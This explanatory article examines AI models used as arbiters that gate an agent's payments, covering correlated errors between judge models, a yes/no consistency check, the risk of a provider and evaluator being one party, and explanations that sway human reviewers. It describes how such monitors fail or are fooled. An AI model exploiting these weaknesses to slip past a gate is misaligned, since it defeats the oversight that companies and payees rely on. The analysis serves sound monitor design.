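A developer in the forum discussion of *ERC-8183* describes an evaluator that consults Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. In a test, two models confirmed the work and one found the evidence insufficient, so the evaluator refused payment. Another participant warns that the provider and the evaluator could be one party with two accounts. The provider would get paid for nothing, and the record would look normal.

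### Different models, published reasoning and human appeal

Choosing a more accurate arbiter may reduce shared errors more than choosing one from a different company, which is the usual remedy. If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept a given false claim 4.2 percent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3 percent, while halving both error rates at the original correlation reduces it to 2.0 percent. Gorbett and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from pairing models from different families, which reduced shared errors slightly under one method and increased them slightly under another.

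The paper also describes a check that doesn't require knowing the truth. The gate asks each model two separate questions, whether the goods arrived and whether they did not. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong on one of them. In the models' written answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30 and 78 percent of shared errors. It can't detect a model that gets both questions wrong, because the two answers are consistent with each other.

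If an arbiter model publishes its reasoning, the losing party can find any source the model misread, but the reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Kota cites research in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct. A reviewer would do better to read the documents before the model's argument.

An appeal to a person offers more protection, as long as someone notices the error and the payment can wait. The person hearing the appeal then becomes the final reviewer. If most cases are appealed, the company has saved little time or money.

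### When a second AI still helps

A company that gates an AI agent's actions because it can't trust the agent may end up relying on a second AI to run the gate. This can still be an improvement if the second AI has a much narrower job. A purchasing agent reads suppliers' emails, chooses among many tools and decides what to buy, while its arbiter might only compare a signed receipt with a purchase order and answer "yes", "no" or "not enough evidence". Kota's models couldn't answer "not enough evidence", and Kota attributes some of their errors to this.

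The arbiter in this example needs no payment credentials, no web access and no contact with the supplier. The company can test it on a thousand old invoices with known answers, then have a person re-check a random sample of its rulings every month. Testing everything the purchasing agent might do would be much harder. Nobody who gains from the payment should write the arbiter's prompt or choose its documents.

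The benefit also depends on what the arbiter replaces. With the earlier error rate of 5 percent and correlation of 0.36, the arbiter would stop about 61 of every 100 false claims that had fooled the agent. If nobody checked those claims before, that is a large gain. If the arbiter replaces a clerk who caught 80 of every 100, the company will pay about 19 more false invoices per 100 such claims.
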